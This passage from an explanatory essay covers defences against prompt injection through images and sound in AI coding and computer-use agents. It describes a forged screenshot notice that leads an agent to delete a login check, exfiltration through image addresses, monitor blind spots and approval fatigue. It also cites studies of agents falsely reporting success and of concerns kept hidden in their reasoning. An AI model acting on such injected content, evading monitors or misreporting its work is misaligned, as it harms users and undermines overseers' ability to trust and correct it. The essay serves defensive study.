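*From Models to Services* notes that the design can't express a task whose steps must depend on untrusted data. Debugging is often like this, because each clue determines which file to open next. The maintainer could keep the stranger's material in quarantine and give an ordinary coding agent only the completed form, but that agent would need its own limits.

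### Simpler limits

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. The maintainer can't remove the untrusted content, because the agent must read the bug report to do its task, but can restrict the other two.

| Limit | What it could prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege, or only the access that the task requires | Publishing a release or reading the maintainer's email | Harmful edits to files that the agent has to change |
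| A sandbox with a separate copy of the project | Damage to the maintainer's computer and other files | Bad code that the maintainer later accepts |
| Restricted network access | Sending access keys to the stranger's server | Posting them on a permitted site |
| Short-lived credentials | Using a stolen key next week | Using it during the task |
| Confirmation before irreversible acts | A release that the maintainer didn't want | Harmful steps that look routine |

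All five act after the agent has perceived its input, so they work equally well whether the instruction was in text, an image or a sound. In Ghostcommit, one of the two image attacks on coding assistants from July 2026, a sandbox that held no secrets would have left the agent with nothing to copy. In the other, InkJect, the harm was the added login system itself, which a sandbox, a network rule or an expiring key would not have kept out of the project.

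Network limits have to cover pictures that the agent displays as well as those it reads. Willison warned in a 2023 post that an agent can leak private data by showing an image from an outside address, because the address can contain the data. An agent should therefore load images only from approved sites and offer links only to those sites.

A computer-use agent could work in a sandbox that shows only the calendar app, so that its screenshots can't include an unrelated advertisement or the maintainer's appointments. A voice agent could require a tap or a fingerprint before a serious action, because a nearby loudspeaker could play a spoken "yes" as easily as the original command.

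Users can also limit an agent by making more specific requests. In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini without a defence, standard text attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside material, and 43.3% when the user specified the whole task. "Correct the date calculation and change nothing else" is therefore safer than "do what this report asks", and its scope is easier for the harness to enforce.

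Confirmation requests are easy to add, but they should be rare. Willison expects people who have to approve everything to start clicking "OK" as fast as they can. COBRA questions the user before the run begins, so hostile content can't trigger the questions. Its planner asks for important details missing from a request, such as a delivery address, and did so in 20 of 22 test cases. The agent completed 10 of 11 harmless tasks when a simulated user supplied the missing detail, but none when the user told it to rely on the address on file, because it would not act on a record it couldn't verify.

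## What monitors and human supervisors can see

A request for confirmation protects the calendar app only if the maintainer can tell from it that something is wrong. Likewise, a monitor, which is a separate model or program that checks the agent's work as it happens, helps only if it can detect the problem from what it receives. The maintainer and the monitor usually see much less than the agent does, and they often don't see the stranger's picture and recording.

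### What reaches each overseer

Suppose the screenshot contains a forged notice that the login check must be removed, and the agent obeys it.

| Who | What they usually receive | What they get of the forged notice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The resized screenshot, sampled frames, sound and all the text | The notice, as part of a picture |
| A monitor limited to actions | The maintainer's request and the agent's commands | Nothing |
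| A monitor with a full text log | Captions, transcripts, commands and perhaps the agent's reasoning | Whatever a captioning model or the agent put into words |
| A monitor with screenshots | The pictures and some or all of the text | The notice, if the picture arrives at a readable size |
| The maintainer | A summary, a list of changed lines or a request for approval | The deletion, with the agent's explanation |

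A text log of the session might record that the agent opened an image, edited the login page and proposed removing "an outdated check", but not what the image contained. Adding a caption might not fill the gap, because a captioning model could well describe a month view with an event on the wrong day and leave out the notice. Nothing in the log shows that the claim that the check is outdated came from the stranger.

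Some monitors deliberately exclude part of the agent's transcript. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the results of those calls because hostile content usually enters through them, and removes the agent's own comments so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow something dangerous. The classifier can often judge an action without this material, since sending access keys to an unknown address, for example, is wrong whatever prompted it. In Anthropic's tests, adding the material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

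The drawback is that the classifier can't trace the source of the agent's decisions. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. The calendar app has a bigger problem, because this design lets the agent edit files inside the project without the classifier checking the edits. Anthropic reasons that users can review those edits later through version control. The classifier would therefore miss the deleted login check, and only the maintainer could catch it.

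Using another agent as a reviewer may not help. Ding and colleagues left coding agents out of their desktop tests because these agents never receive screenshots and so could not see on-screen dangers. A coding agent reviewing the calendar agent's work could not see them either.

### Keeping the pictures and the sound

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, November 2026) sets out what a harness should record so that someone can later explain an agent's actions. This is harder with screens than with text. A harness can drop a long command output from the model's input and fetch it again later, but once a page has changed, a new screenshot won't show what the agent saw.

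Screenshots also take up far more space than text. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a run with a thousand recorded events produces about half a megabyte of text records, while full screenshots would take hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes. A service with a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte of text daily, or at least hundreds of terabytes of screenshots.

Many harnesses therefore replace older screenshots with text summaries or compressed copies, and summaries lose information. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which automatic summaries kept an average of 17% of the user's constraints, so an instruction such as "change nothing else" could easily disappear. They also cite a study of agents' long-term memory in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped the limits on how far to trust its source. Weeks later, the calendar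 agent might recall the claim that the login check is outdated as an established fact about the project. No one has yet measured how well constraints survive when a harness condenses screenshots.

Even with a complete record, the maintainer can't undo everything the agent did. They can restore deleted code, but they can't unsend a message or take back a form submitted to a live website. This is a reason to check such actions before they happen, and to record the effect the harness predicted for each one.

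#### What a sufficient record would hold

Shah and Kathrotia propose an entry each time material enters the agent's input, changes form or leads to an action. Applied to the calendar app, the record would include:

- the time, the step, and whether the user, the model or the harness acted
- the source of each input, how far to trust it, and a hash, which is a short fingerprint of its contents
- the same details for each output, so that an investigator can follow a claim from the screenshot to a caption and then to the plan
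- the exact action, and for a click, the element clicked and the screenshot the agent was using
- the approval behind the action, and how many times the agent has already used that approval
- the results of any checks, and the limits the user had set

Each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, which makes later tampering detectable. The harness writes the entries to a store that the agent can't change, because a model may misreport what it read.

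A hash can confirm that two images are identical but can't recreate either of them, so the harness has to save the images as well. To save space and protect privacy, Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing cropped regions, storing only the differences between frames, or blacking out personal data. In this example, though, cropping to the area around each click might remove the forged notice elsewhere on the screen.

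The paper covers screens, but the same reasoning applies to sound, since a remark in a shared office can't be recorded afterwards. Storage space is less of a problem, because an hour of uncompressed speech takes about 115 megabytes at 16,000 samples per second, a common rate for speech recognition. Ordinary audio compression would shrink this, but it works partly by discarding sounds that louder ones mask, which may include a faint injected voice. A full recording would also capture colleagues who never agreed to be recorded.

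Shah and Kathrotia tested their design in 240 simulated sessions. Half contained a planted fault, such as an injected instruction with a false source or a constraint lost in a summary.

| Type of log | Faults detected | False alarm rate | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace of the agent's activity | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
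| Proposed record, checks by ordinary software | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Proposed record, with some checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the information that links each output to its sources from the full record reduced correct identification of the faulty step to 48.3% of cases. That was the largest loss from removing any one part, which supports keeping source labels even if a harness can't record the rest. The near-perfect scores are less informative because the same researchers chose the faults and designed the record to expose them. The researchers also don't describe any of the faults as an attack through an image.

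### Monitors that read the screen

A multimodal monitor receives the screenshot along with the user's request, the agent's proposed action and sometimes its reasoning. It can then check whether the user or something on the screen prompted the action. In the calendar example, it could connect the forged notice to the agent's reasoning about an outdated check and to the deletion. A monitor that receives only actions could detect the deletion but could not tell whether the user had asked for it.

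Evidence on how well this works is thin. In the small tests of CaMeL-NOVA, an independent model that checked screenshots missed half of the forged cookie notices. Larger studies measure other kinds of trouble:

- *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested whether language models could recognise deliberately malicious computer tasks. They typically caught 65–85% of them and did consistently better on ordinary malicious prompts. Summarising the agent's steps in stages before judging them raised the detection rate, so a summary that loses detail can still make a pattern easier to find.
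- *CURA* (2026) describes a monitor that watches for signs that a computer-use agent is failing at its task. It caught 42.3% of failures, with a false alarm rate of 6.6%. Half of its warnings came at least 31 steps before the end of the run.
- Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of 52 overeager actions from real coding sessions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

CURA also gives a reason to monitor agents while they work. Of 71 failed runs, 64 ended with the agent claiming success, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. A hijacked agent might be harder for this kind of monitor to catch, though, because it can carry out both the attacker's instruction and the user's task without visible difficulty.

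Rates like these depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of Anthropic's system on 128 requests that varied in specificity and risk. The system missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. This is a secondhand account, and another AI model did most of the labelling, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the contrast with Anthropic's 17% miss rate suggests that vague requests such as "clean up the old branches" are much harder to judge. This fits the misses that Anthropic examined, where the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

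If the stranger's screenshot deceives the agent, it may also deceive a monitor that reads it, especially if both run on similar models. Shah and Kathrotia note that attackers can target any model-based check that processes untrusted material. They describe a partial remedy, similar to the dual-model design, in which the model extracts only specific facts and ordinary software decides what to allow.

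A harness could also combine a monitor that sees screenshots with one that doesn't, and raise an alarm whenever either flags a problem. A hostile image then can't suppress alarms from the monitor that doesn't see it. The image could still cause false alarms, and a user who gets enough of those may turn the whole system off.

### What written reasoning reveals

A monitor without screenshots could learn about the forged notice from the agent's chain of thought, but only if the agent mentions it. The agent might write that a notice in the screenshot requires the change, which identifies the source, or it might write only that the login check is outdated, which repeats the notice's claim without showing where it came from. If the attacker altered pixels and used no words, the agent may have nothing to quote and might clearly and confidently describe the wrong button as the right one.

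An agent that takes audio input may also attribute speech to the wrong person. If a voice agent mistakes a stranger's remark for the maintainer's, it will probably describe the remark in its reasoning as a request from "the user". A monitor that has only the text would have no evidence of the mistake.

An agent may notice something odd without telling anyone. *ScamWorld* (2026), a test of web agents on fraudulent sites, examined 220 cases in which an agent noted a concern about a site in its last steps but was deceived anyway. In 164 of them, the agent wrote about the concern in its reasoning but never in a response, so a monitor without access to the reasoning would have missed it. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, rarely wrote a response before the final action.

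This is fairly strong evidence for giving monitors the reasoning as well. It doesn't show how monitors would cope with a doctored image or recording, because the agents were reacting to ordinary page content such as implausible investment returns. No one seems to have published figures on how often a model's reasoning correctly identifies an image or a sound as the source of an instruction. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, removing the chain of thought lowered detection only modestly, which suggests that the actions alone revealed most of the malicious tasks. Actions would reveal less in the case of the login check, since deleting it looks like normal maintenance.

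Reasoning may also become less useful for monitoring as models change. OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, based largely on adversarial tests. The company concludes that developers need ways to audit models that don't depend on reading their reasoning.

Anthropic's classifier judges a model's actions and never reads its reasoning. Anthropic treats checking actions and reading the reasoning as complementary. Checking actions can catch a model whose reasoning hides its aim, while reading the reasoning can catch one whose actions look harmless.

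### Whether people notice

People are the last check in many systems, and several studies from 2026 suggest that they are a weak one. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as ranking job applicants, answering email and reviewing code, to do with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Afterwards, they asked the participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

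| Warning shown to participants | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task | 25.0% |

These rates include people who answered "unsure", and only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Technical experts did no better than other users. In a scenario where the agent recommended a malicious code package, none of the experts who got only the opening notice reported anything odd, compared with 8.1% of the others. Participants were paid to finish tasks in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own work. The attacks worked through documents, messages and tools rather than images or sound, but an attack hidden in a picture would presumably be no easier to notice.

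The login check is a further difficulty because the tests pass without it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people supervising a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed every visible check but broke one of the written requirements. Participants fixed this kind of defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking supervisors how sure they are would reveal little.

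Participants readily spotted faulty code when a check visibly failed, but the failure made them more vigilant only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The time they spent was a better sign of care than their confidence. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Skilled programmers did better, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

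#### Approval by habit

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

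Anthropic's automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. People refused only six that it would have allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since fewer interruptions make its product more attractive. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. But the decline over a session is consistent with approval becoming a habit. The developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar requests, sometimes under time pressure.

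Many people stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31 reports, requests showed a command but not its effect. Permission to run a setup script, for example, covers whatever code the script contains.

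### When human approval helps

The maintainer knows things that no monitor does, such as whether the login check is really outdated. People can also prevent harm without recognising an attack. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise a web agent on pages with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. In 14 of 16 tasks, supervisors fell for the manipulation less often than people who did the task alone. Supervisors often avoided it by stopping the agent as soon as it did something unexpected.

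Participants supervising the agent were slightly less likely to notice the manipulation than people working alone, because they mostly looked at whatever the agent had selected. Eight participants said they often missed actions because they were switching between a text panel and the live screen, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

People seem to examine plans more carefully than individual actions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission requests, although some of those rejections presumably reflect taste rather than safety. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 48 people, found that agents took fewer problematic actions when oversight centred on a plan, but that such oversight was less helpful for correcting those actions once they were under way. Timing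 also matters. In the calendar app example, a plan written after the agent has read the screenshot may already list the login check as something to remove, with a convincing reason.

Experienced users appear to approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something looks wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who also set limits before a task, planned it with the agent and reviewed the result. These habits make oversight depend less on any single approval, but interrupting works only if the user can see something unusual.

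Better approval requests would also help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that some products ask whether to allow an action without giving any context, while others show the raw command. Most people would learn little from either. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that the harness put its own warning above the agent's description, because a model can attach a reassuring explanation to a dangerous command.

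Approval requests can also be rare. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), agents completed all 97 harmless tasks with an average of 0.75 requests per task, although software simulated the user. According to the paper, approval protects only against the effects it covers, so a harness that requires approval for publishing but not for editing would leave the login check exposed until the release.

A useful request to the maintainer would show the deleted lines and note that the original task concerned only dates. It would also show the part of the screenshot that prompted the deletion, labelled as coming from a stranger. The harness can show and label that part only if it kept the image and recorded its source.
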